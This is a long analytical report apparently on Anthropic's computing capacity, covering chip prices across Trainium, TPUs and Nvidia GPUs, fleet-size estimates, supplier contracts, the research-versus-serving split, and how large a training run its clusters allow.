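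Anthropic probably pays less than most customers. Its estimated price is at the low end of what Patel and colleagues have heard Google charges outsiders, and they expect Google to give a discount to a customer that buys so much and helps improve the chips. Even so, they calculate that Google's operating margin on the deal is higher than what cloud companies earn on most large Nvidia contracts.

Amazon also expects to keep part of the saving. It told shareholders that at scale Trainium would cut its capital spending by tens of billions of dollars a year, and it expects an operating margin several percentage points higher than if it used other companies' chips for inference.

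Competition from TPUs may also have lowered Nvidia's effective prices. Patel and colleagues claim that OpenAI saved about 30 per cent on its Nvidia fleet before using a single TPU, because Nvidia offered to invest in its customers rather than cut prices. If Anthropic could get the same discount on a GB200, the cost would fall from $2.29 to $1.60 an hour, the estimated price of Ironwood. Ironwood would then be slightly more expensive per peak FLOP. This is the most favourable case for Nvidia, because it treats the investment as a discount even though Nvidia receives shares in return. Still, the saving from using TPUs may be smaller when measured against the best offer Anthropic could negotiate with Nvidia than against Nvidia's ordinary prices.

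### Whether speed and resale value make Nvidia cheaper

Nvidia usually argues that price per chip is the wrong way to compare its systems with cheaper rivals. It says a faster system does more work with the same building and electricity, and that an owner can resell GPUs or rent them to almost anyone.

The argument about speed applies to Trainium2, because a gigawatt of Trainium2 needs as much building as a gigawatt of GB200s but does less arithmetic. Including $10.6 billion for the building lowers the price per gigawatt at which Trainium2 hardware would match the GB200 from $22 billion to $26 billion down to $18 billion to $23 billion. The argument doesn't apply to Ironwood, which does more FP8 arithmetic per gigawatt than either Blackwell system.

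Nvidia's newer Rubin chips compare better with Ironwood. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found that an early Rubin system serving DeepSeek R1 did five times as much work per dollar as a GB200 rack and 5.4 times as much per megawatt. An advantage that large would easily outweigh Ironwood's lower price. However, it comes from one serving test, and Nvidia's own training results show a much smaller gain, with Rubin running 1.4 to 2 times as fast as GB300 on the same number of GPUs.

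Whether Rubin is cheaper than Ironwood for training depends on Rubin's price. On SemiAnalysis' 2025 figures, and assuming equal utilisation for Ironwood and the GB300, a Rubin GPU twice as fast as a GB300 would match Ironwood's training cost at about $3.47 an hour, 28 per cent more than the GB300 costs. If Rubin were only 1.4 times as fast, it would have to cost $2.43 an hour, which is less than the GB300. Rubin could therefore be cheaper than Ironwood on Nvidia's best benchmark but more expensive on its worst. Rubin will also compete with Google's next chips.

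Resale value is harder to test because there is no large market in used TPUs. If Ironwood is 24 per cent cheaper per peak FLOP than the GB200 and used TPUs are worthless, resale would close the gap only if it recovered roughly 24 per cent of everything the owner had spent on the GB200s, including power and buildings. That is more than 24 per cent of the purchase price. Amazon expects its chips and servers to last five or six years, so five-year-old hardware seems unlikely to sell for that much, though a severe shortage could make it possible.

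The SpaceXAI contract is evidence that Nvidia chips are more flexible. SpaceXAI could rent its chips to a competitor at a high price because Anthropic, like nearly every AI developer, already had software for them. An owner of Trainium chips or TPUs would have far fewer potential customers. Broadcom is backing most of the TPU loans, perhaps partly because lenders doubt both the racks' resale value and Anthropic's ability to pay.

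Anthropic doesn't directly bear most of this risk because it leases or rents its chips. The chips' later value affects Anthropic mainly through the rent the owners charge.

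## How much computing power Anthropic has and how it is used

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, roughly two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI. Its spending suggests that it used an average of two to four million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. About half of that quarter's spending went to expensive short-term capacity, probably mostly Nvidia GPUs, because Anthropic's needs grew faster than its supply of Trainium chips and TPUs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers.

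### The estimate for the end of 2025

In May 2026 Epoch AI said only that Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives a median estimate of 1.19 million, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 842,000 to 1.717 million. The estimate covers all the chips Anthropic used for research, training and serving, nearly all of them rented.

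The main input is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI itself. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also assumes that Trainium2 used between 35 and 70 per cent of the power. It treats the remaining chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, as one group because they do about the same amount of computing per watt. With the middle values, the calculation is:

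1,380 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents

Here 754 and 977 are the H100-equivalents per megawatt for Trainium2 and for the other chips. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the total only from 1.30 to 1.11 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the memo's power figure.

Counts of Trainium2 chips are consistent with this total. Besides the 470,000 or so H100-equivalents in Indiana, Epoch AI lists about 200,000 at an Amazon data centre in Mississippi. At least one industry analyst believes the Mississippi site also holds Trainium chips for Anthropic. If Claude was already running on a million Trainium2 chips by then, as Amazon had forecast, the chips would have used about 870 megawatts, or 62 per cent of the 1.4 gigawatts. That share is towards the top of Epoch AI's range.

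Estimating from spending gives a lower total. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42 per cent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Epoch AI calculates from OpenAI's spending that the company had 1.64 million H100-equivalents. At the same price per H100-equivalent, Anthropic would have had about 680,000. A million Trainium2 chips would make up nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for TPUs or Nvidia GPUs. The estimate is almost certainly too low, because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper and some of Anthropic's capacity, including four buildings in Indiana that opened in December, arrived too late in the year to add much to the bill.

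Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, with a range of 145,000 to 298,000. On that estimate, Anthropic's computing power grew almost sixfold in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about 4.5-fold. But the 2024 figure is based on spending and the 2025 figure on electrical power. The spending method gives a lower estimate for Anthropic in 2025, so it may also give a lower one for 2024, and the true growth may have been slower.

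### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less computing power than OpenAI. The ranges are a little less conclusive: if the errors in the two estimates are independent, they imply about a 90% chance that OpenAI had more computing power by any margin.

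The two companies' totals also differ in what they include. When customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic pays for the computing, so Epoch AI counts it in Anthropic's total, where it makes up roughly 10 per cent. Microsoft paid for the computing when it sold access to OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI leaves that out. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25 per cent and widen its lead.

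The estimate for Google DeepMind has the widest range because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that perhaps four million were working. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. Its computing power could have been anywhere from less than Anthropic's to more than OpenAI's.

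SpaceXAI's range is narrow because almost all of its chips at the end of 2025 were at two well-documented sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Its position has changed most since then. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone was about half of SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and would have made Anthropic's a quarter larger.

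Even the largest of these developers uses a modest share of the world's AI computing power. Anthropic had about 7 per cent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were in operation at the end of 2025.

### Capacity from Microsoft, SpaceXAI, AMD and others

| Supplier | Chips | Power | Sum | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nvidia | About 1 GW | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 |
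| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | 1.2–1.7 GW (estimate) | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 |
| AMD | AMD MI450 | Up to 2 GW | – | First half of 2027 |
| Lambda and Nscale | – | At least 0.46 GW | $80 billion | – |

Anthropic signed its agreement with Microsoft in November 2025, but the spending period began a year later. The minimum spend averages $6.7 billion a year, according to Sean. At SemiAnalysis' estimated cost of $2.29 per GPU per hour, that would pay for about 330,000 GB200 GPUs, or 850,000 H100-equivalents.

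SpaceXAI could deliver much sooner because it had already built Colossus 1. Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once everything is delivered, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At the first contract's price of about $5.27 per chip-hour, that would rent about 800,000 GPUs, which would use 1.2 gigawatts if they were all H100s or 1.7 gigawatts if they were all GB200s. The upper figure is probably too high, because that many GB200s would amount to two million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.7 million that Colossus 1 and an expanded Colossus 2 would have together. SpaceXAI probably charges more per chip for its newer GPUs.

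The AMD deal dates from July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), the chips will come in racks of 72 GPUs, each rack rated at up to 1.4 × 10^18 operations per second in FP8. If that is a dense figure, each GPU's rated speed is almost ten times that of an H100 and slightly higher than that of Nvidia's Rubin. AMD also plans to use Claude to improve ROCm, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA.

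In August 2026 Anthropic signed six-year contracts with two smaller cloud companies, Lambda and Nscale. If the contracts covered only the published minimum of 460 megawatts, they would cost about $29 billion per gigawatt per year, more than even SpaceXAI's first contract implies, so they probably cover considerably more capacity. Anthropic also made a $9 billion computing deal with Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin miner, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's data centres.

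Some of this capacity may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the conditions in the November filing. AMD's deal depends on terms such as pricing and financing, Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Anthropic expects to make nearly all of its conditional or cancellable payments after September 2027.

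Anthropic's access to SpaceXAI's capacity could end before then. With 90 days' notice, one agreement could end in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors assumes this is the first capacity Anthropic would give up, because it is so expensive. But SpaceXAI can also cancel, and if it did in the spring, Anthropic would have to replace more than a gigawatt within months.

### How much Anthropic had in 2026

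Epoch AI has not published an estimate for any date after December 2025. In May it cited outside forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. According to Parekh, the newsletter Measured AI projected in October that Anthropic would have 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028.

Five gigawatts is possible if every supplier delivers on time:

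| Capacity | Gigawatts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.4 | OpenAI's memo |
| New Carlisle, January to March 2026 | 0.3 | Epoch AI's site estimate |
| Amazon's April agreement | Nearly 1 | Amazon's promise, with 0.13 identified at New Carlisle |
| Google's October 2025 agreement | More than 1 | Anthropic's expectation |
| SpaceXAI | 1.2–1.7 | Estimate from the monthly payment |

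These add up to about 5 gigawatts, but outsiders can confirm only a small part of what Amazon and Google promised for 2026. The sum leaves out the TPUs at Lake Mariner because they may already be counted in Google's gigawatt.

Anthropic's spending gives a rough check on how much computing power it was running before the end of the year. It spent about $3.4 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026. If it had 1.19 million H100-equivalents throughout the quarter, it paid about $1.30 an hour for each. It spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. The other $4.9 billion would have paid for 1.7 million H100-equivalents at $1.30 an hour, or 3.2 million at the estimated price of Ironwood, about $0.69 an hour.

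The short-term money would have bought less. At SpaceXAI's price, $5.0 billion would rent about 430,000 Nvidia GPUs for the quarter, or between 0.4 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents depending on the GPU model. Anthropic's average total would be between 2.1 and 4.3 million H100-equivalents. The true figure is more likely to be in the lower half of that range, since some of the spending went on storage, ordinary processors and other services. A 5-gigawatt fleet would have at least about five million H100-equivalents, so Anthropic would have to add a lot of computing power in the last months of the year to reach the forecast.

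Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If Anthropic's spending in the fourth quarter only matched that of the third, it would spend $28.7 billion over the year. That would be 57 per cent of OpenAI's total, up from 42 per cent in 2025. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the growth in OpenAI's spending at threefold a year. Anthropic is probably catching up more slowly in computing power than in spending, because its short-term contracts are expensive.

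OpenAI's long-term plans are also larger. It expects to have at least 10 gigawatts in 2027 and is aiming for 30 by 2030. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, a Chinese summary of a count by The Information, reports that Anthropic's deals since October 2025 total at least 14.8 gigawatts, on top of the 1 to 2 gigawatts it had before. OpenAI's 30 gigawatts is a target and Anthropic's figure is a sum of contracts, so the true gap may be smaller. However, the Better Data Center Project expects the Anthropic sites it could identify to provide at most 9.6 gigawatts in 2028. Measured AI projects that Anthropic will have more than 15 gigawatts that year, which would require at least 5 more at sites that outsiders have not yet identified.

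### The share of Trainium chips and TPUs

At the end of 2025, Trainium2 provided about 46 per cent of Anthropic's computing power by Epoch AI's central estimates. TPUs and Nvidia GPUs provided the rest, but the split between them is not public.

In the spending estimate for the third quarter of 2026, short-term Nvidia capacity accounts for half the spending but only 12 to 39 per cent of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic also rents Nvidia GPUs on longer contracts, so Trainium chips and TPUs probably made up between half and four-fifths of the total. This assumes that the short-term capacity was mostly SpaceXAI's. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

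Amazon and Google account for 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts in The Information's count, or 74 per cent. The count seems to leave out SpaceXAI, because the other deals already add up to about that total. Including SpaceXAI's capacity, once fully delivered, would lower the share to about two-thirds. Either figure could slightly overstate the share from Trainium chips and TPUs, since Amazon and Google also rent out Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors.

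Anthropic's turn to SpaceXAI shows that it could not get Trainium chips and TPUs as quickly as it wanted. It told investors that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, and it blamed that capacity for most of the fall in its adjusted operating margin, from 19 to 15 per cent. Anthropic would have had little reason to pay so much if it had enough cheaper chips.

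Late construction is part of the explanation. In September, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because gigawatt projects were lagging. TPU production has also risen only recently. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with the combined computing power of two million H100s, twice that of the second quarter's shipments. Chips often take months to install, so many of these will have begun running near the end of the year or later, and Google will keep some.

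But the larger cause was probably that demand rose faster than Anthropic had planned for. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and by then it was far too late to order a new campus for that summer. The year's wait for Microsoft's capacity suggests that choosing Nvidia for new data centres would not have solved the problem. SpaceXAI's advantage was that its clusters were already running.

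Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its Direct sites open. If the sites open late, Anthropic will have to keep renting from SpaceXAI or do without that capacity.

### Research and serving

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

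Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives a more precise figure for the cost of serving customers: $2.4 billion, or 27 per cent of the total. The same article gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but this can't be right, because it is more than Anthropic's whole computing bill. The figure probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

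According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025. Anthropic therefore seems to put a larger share into research, which partly makes up for its smaller fleet. If both companies had kept these proportions at the end of 2025, each would have had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. This comparison is rough because it applies shares of spending from different periods to chips.

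### Why spending shares are not chip shares

The same work can account for very different shares of a company's computing spending depending on which chips do it. Suppose a company gets 80 units of computing at $1 each from long-term contracts and 20 units at $3 each from short-term ones. If it serves its customers using only the 20 short-term units, serving accounts for 20 per cent of its computing but 43 per cent of its spending. If it uses 20 of the long-term units instead, serving accounts for only 14 per cent of its spending. Anthropic doesn't disclose which chips it uses for which work.

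A single chip may also serve customers at busy hours and train models at night. An accountant can split its cost according to the hours spent on each, but the chip still has to be available for customers when demand peaks. If serving uses 27 per cent of chip-hours on average, it may need a much larger share of the chips on a weekday afternoon.

An estimate for the River Bend site in Louisiana suggests that serving may use a larger share of the chips than of the money. Parekh reports that the site's 245 megawatts could bring in about $1.3 billion a month if Anthropic used them only for serving. At that rate, the third quarter's revenue of $17.0 billion would have needed about 1.1 gigawatts. If Anthropic had 2 to 4 gigawatts then, serving would have used between 27 and 53 per cent of it. But the $1.3 billion is based on investors' and analysts' estimates, and newer chips do more work per megawatt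 than many of those Anthropic already has.

### How quickly the division can change

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, while its computing costs rose by about two-thirds. Price changes and more efficient software could explain some of the difference, but Anthropic probably also moved chips from research to serving customers. The split between the two may therefore have changed considerably between January and June, which the first-half average would not show.

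Revenue per dollar of computing fell in the third quarter. If serving customers still cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the first half, it cost $2.5 billion, or 25 per cent of the quarter's computing bill. Anthropic could probably have met third-quarter demand with the computing capacity it had in the second quarter by cutting research. It paid for short-term capacity instead, which suggests it was unwilling to give up much research to serve customers.

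In the short term, Anthropic makes more money by using its chips to serve customers. Renting the chips for River Bend might cost Anthropic about $200 million a month, so using them for research would mean giving up more than $1 billion a month in gross profit as long as customers were waiting. But Anthropic has to keep training better models to keep those customers.

Anthropic can switch chips most easily between serving customers and reinforcement learning, because both use the chips in much the same way. Switching chips between serving and a large pretraining run is harder, because pretraining needs many chips on one fast network, while Anthropic can serve customers from scattered sites of 20 or 30 megawatts. New small sites could therefore take over some serving and free chips at a large campus such as New Carlisle for training, even if Anthropic never trained models at the small sites.

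## How large a training run the clusters allow

Half a million Trainium2 chips could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and a million Ironwood TPUs about 6 × 10^27. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The clusters are far larger than a run of that size needs, so the number of chips is a poor guide to how much compute went into a particular model.

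### The upper bounds

Each figure is the number of chips multiplied by peak BF16 speed per chip, utilisation and time. Utilisation is set at 35 per cent, near the lower end of the usual range for large runs, and time at 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds.

Trainium2: 500,000 × 6.67 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Ironwood: 1,000,000 × 2.307 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP

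The first calculation uses chips that Amazon had running in October 2025. The second uses the maximum number of chips that Google agreed to provide and assumes they are all Ironwoods. Outsiders can trace only about 75,000 of Anthropic's TPUs to a known site.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Values | 500,000 Trainium2 | 1 million Ironwood | High ÷ low |
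|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips in the run | 10–100% | 0.9–9.1 × 10^26 | 0.6–6.3 × 10^27 | 10 |
| Utilisation | 20–50% | 5.2–13 × 10^26 | 3.6–9.0 × 10^27 | 2.5 |
| Length | 60–150 days | 6.1–15 × 10^26 | 4.2–10 × 10^27 | 2.5 |
| Precision | BF16 or FP8 | 9.1–18 × 10^26 | 6.3–13 × 10^27 | 2 |

The share of chips used for the run affects the estimate most and is the hardest input to find out. The low value, 10 per cent, is roughly the share of OpenAI's research computing budget that went into final training runs in 2024. A plausible error in utilisation changes the estimate by a factor of two or three at most, although utilisation gets more attention in comparisons of Trainium with Nvidia. The FP8 figures are optimistic because utilisation usually falls at lower precision.

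A developer could raise the total compute by training for longer, but methods improve during the run. One outside guess for 2026 is that better methods triple what each FLOP achieves within a year. At that rate, by the time a year-long run finished, a new run could match its model with a third of the compute.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude

McCandlish's statement is the most specific public evidence on Claude's training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs. He said the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs include some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some took considerably less than that. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, according to backslashN's LessWrong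 post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

At 35 per cent utilisation in BF16, half a million Trainium2 chips would do 10^26 FLOP in ten days, and a million Ironwoods would do it in 34 hours. The same run spread over 90 days would need about 55,000 Trainium2 chips or 16,000 Ironwoods (fewer than two full TPU pods). Even CB3, the small first building at Lake Mariner, probably has enough TPUs for a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

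McCandlish's disclosure was part of a policy argument. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so the disclosure doesn't look like an attempt to avoid regulation. But it does make Anthropic's engineers look good, and outsiders can't yet check it, though they may be able to later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures.

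McCandlish said "most", so there may be exceptions, and they may be the models that matter most here. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov reads the statement as consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov assumes 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. Nesov had guessed the same for the Opus 4 models, but now thinks about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute is more likely. In BF16 at 40 per cent utilisation, that many H100s would do 7.7 × 10^25 in 90 days. Nesov's figures are one person's guesses, inferred from things like the profit margin on serving, and Nesov has just made a large revision to one of them because of McCandlish's statement.

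The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that appear on charts Anthropic published the same day. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. It could come from a much larger training run, but Nesov thinks it might instead be a new model of ordinary size with better methods. The charts don't show which is true. One of them, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), plots pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, against time, and a lower loss can come from more compute or from using it better.

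Amazon says that Anthropic uses Project Rainier to build and deploy Claude, and that Claude runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips, which handle both training and inference. Amazon doesn't specify which Claude models it means, or distinguish pretraining from reinforcement learning.

### Why the runs are so much smaller than the clusters

Timing explains part of the gap, because Anthropic must have trained some of the models it released in early 2026 during 2025, when it had fewer chips. But timing can't explain all of a gap this wide, because Rainier already had nearly half a million chips in October 2025.

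The cost of serving is probably a larger reason. When developers have more training compute, they normally spend it on both a bigger model and more text. If they keep the two in proportion, the model's size grows with the square root of the compute. With 60 tokens of text for each parameter that the model uses per token, a ratio Nesov considers plausible, the results are:

| Training compute | Parameters used per token | Tokens of text |
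|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.5 trillion | 32 trillion |
| 9.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 trillion | 95 trillion |
| 6.3 × 10^27 | 4.2 trillion | 250 trillion |

The computation needed to generate each token grows with the number of parameters, so a model from the largest run would need about eight times as much per token as one from a run of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic was short of serving capacity for much of 2026, so it had good reason to prefer smaller models. It could also train a large model and use its outputs to train smaller ones, which Nesov suspects happened with Opus 4.8.

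Experiments take most of the rest. Downing reported that Anthropic put less than a third of its computing budget into serving in the first half of 2026. If research had two-thirds of a fleet of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, the estimate for the end of 2025, throughout those six months, it could have performed 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation in BF16. A single run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 2 per cent of that chip time, and ten would use less than a quarter. Reinforcement learning would raise these shares somewhat, since generating attempts keeps the arithmetic units less busy. Still, most of the research fleet must have been doing something other than final training runs.

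McCandlish concludes more broadly that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Amazon, which sells the chips, says more training compute makes Claude smarter. Both can be true, because finding better algorithms takes experiments that need chips. A company can therefore buy a huge cluster mainly to learn how to make its final training runs smaller.

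### Amazon's "five times"

When Amazon announced in October 2025 that Rainier was in use, it said the cluster "provides more than five times the compute power" that Anthropic had used to train its previous models. This describes the cluster's capacity and doesn't mean that the next Claude would take five times as much compute to train.

Compute power is a rate, so the fivefold claim most naturally compares one cluster with another. A fifth of Rainier's half a million chips is 100,000, or about 67,000 H100-equivalents, which is a reasonable upper limit for the cluster that trained Anthropic's earlier models. Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2024 is 209,000 H100-equivalents, so the older cluster would have been at most about a third of the fleet. Rainier was only about 1.6 times as large as the whole fleet, so the claim can't refer to that.

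In 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, a cluster with a fifth of Rainier's throughput could do at most 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and it could have finished a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 50 days. If Amazon's comparison is accurate, Anthropic didn't need Rainier to train most of the models it released in 2026, at least one at a time. The extra capacity allowed more runs at once, more experiments and more reinforcement learning, and left room for a few models above 10^26 FLOP.

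Amazon doesn't say which models it means by "previous" or whether it measured the two clusters at the same precision. The older cluster may also have used other makes of chip, in which case the ratio of peak speeds could be quite different from the ratio of useful speeds. "More than five times" is therefore little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Capacity that arrives in stages

Even a company that wanted to put all its chips into one training run would find it awkward, because a cluster can grow substantially during the run. The New Carlisle campus grew from 626 megawatts of IT power in December 2025 to 910 in March 2026. A 90-day run that began there in late December could have started with only about two-thirds of the chips on site when it ended.

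A developer can add new chips to a run in progress by loading more copies of the model and either using more examples per update or dividing the same number among more copies. But using more examples per update brings diminishing returns, and spreading the same number more thinly leaves each chip less arithmetic to do during network transfers. It is often simpler to use the new building for a different job.

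Continued pretraining is a way around this. A developer trains a model, releases it, and later resumes training from the saved parameters on whatever hardware is available by then. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably both do this, judging from their published loss figures. If so, a "training run" has no clear end, and two releases with different version numbers may share most of their training compute.

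### Unlike chips in one run

Anthropic's fleet was probably between two and four million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it could train one model, the 90-day bound would be about 5 to 11 × 10^27 FLOP. But the fleet mixes Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, in data centres that belong to different companies.

In ordinary pretraining, every copy of the model finishes its examples before the chips add up the gradients, so the faster copies wait for the slowest. A developer can reduce the wait by giving faster chips more examples, about 3.5 times as many for an Ironwood as for a Trainium2. Differences in software are harder to handle. The same model rounds numbers at different points when compiled by XLA and by Neuron, so the two sets of copies calculate slightly different gradients, and engineers have to decide whether a strange result is a bug or just rounding. The compiler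 fault of August 2025 shows that telling these apart can take a long time even in finished models.

Adding 100,000 Trainium2 chips to a run on 100,000 Ironwoods would raise its peak speed by only 29 per cent. Anthropic could more easily use the Trainium2 chips for a separate job. It seems unlikely to mix makes of chip within a pretraining run, unless it is much shorter on chips for the largest runs than McCandlish's figures suggest.

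### Training across sites

Amazon describes Rainier as one cluster spread over several US data centres, but there is little evidence that a single training run can use all of it. Amazon says that its EFA network connects UltraServers "inside and across data centers" and that the design can scale across multiple data centre buildings. Both statements could describe neighbouring buildings on one campus, where nearly all of Rainier's chips seem to have been in October 2025. A model trained across two distant sites would be stronger evidence than these descriptions of the network.

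How hard it would be to split a training run across sites depends mostly on the model and on how often the sites exchange gradients. Suppose a trillion-parameter model is trained on 500,000 Trainium2 chips, half at each of two sites, with 60 million tokens per update.

1. Each site adds up the gradients from its own chips over the local network. The result is 2 terabytes in BF16.
2. The sites exchange and combine their results, which means sending about 2 terabytes in each direction.
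3. Every chip applies the same update and starts on the next examples.

If the model uses all its parameters for every token, the arithmetic for one update takes 3.1 seconds at 35 per cent utilisation. To keep the gradient exchange from slowing the run, the link between the sites would have to carry about 5 terabits per second each way. A mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token does the arithmetic in 0.3 seconds but must send just as many gradients, so it would need about 52 terabits per second.

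Those connections are very large for links between cities but tiny compared with the networks on site, where the 250,000 chips at each location can together send 50,000 terabits per second over EFA. The delay from distance is less of an obstacle. Light in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. New Carlisle is roughly that far from central Mississippi, where Amazon may have more of Anthropic's Trainium chips. One round trip would take about 0.3% of a three-second update, or 3% of a 0.3-second one.

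A developer can cut the traffic by letting the sites train separately and combining their results less often. If the sites combined results only once every 100 updates, the link would need 52 to 520 gigabits per second. But their copies of the model would drift apart between combinations, and averaging two such copies may give a worse model than training on the same examples with the sites synchronized after every update. Training the sites separately is a form of the asynchronous training that Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought Anthropic would need to develop for clusters of this size.

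Anthropic may not yet have needed to spread a training run across campuses. The first 16 buildings at New Carlisle have the equivalent of about 686,000 H100s, enough for 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Only a larger run would need more than one campus, and it would use at least 18 times as much compute as most of the runs behind the 2026 models.

### Reinforcement learning on other chips

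Running pretraining and reinforcement learning on different hardware is much easier than splitting a single pretraining run that way. Kaplan describes them as separate stages, and a developer only has to copy the parameters from one to the other. A trillion-parameter model in BF16 has 2 terabytes of parameters, which take less than three minutes to copy at 100 gigabits per second.

Reinforcement learning can itself be divided between one group of chips that generates attempts at tasks and another that uses the scored attempts to update the model. The attempts are mostly text, which is very little data, so the main traffic is the updated parameters going back to the generating chips. If the developer sent all 2 terabytes of parameters every ten minutes, each generating site would need about 27 gigabits per second, hundreds or thousands of times less than in the pretraining example. The generating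 sites can therefore be far apart, and they don't have to use the same make of chip.

One drawback is that the generating chips work with slightly outdated parameters between deliveries. Another is that different chips round differently, so the probability a Trainium2 calculated for a word when generating an attempt may not quite match the one a TPU calculates for the same word during the update. The update relies on those probabilities, so small mismatches can add up and make training unstable unless the software corrects for them.

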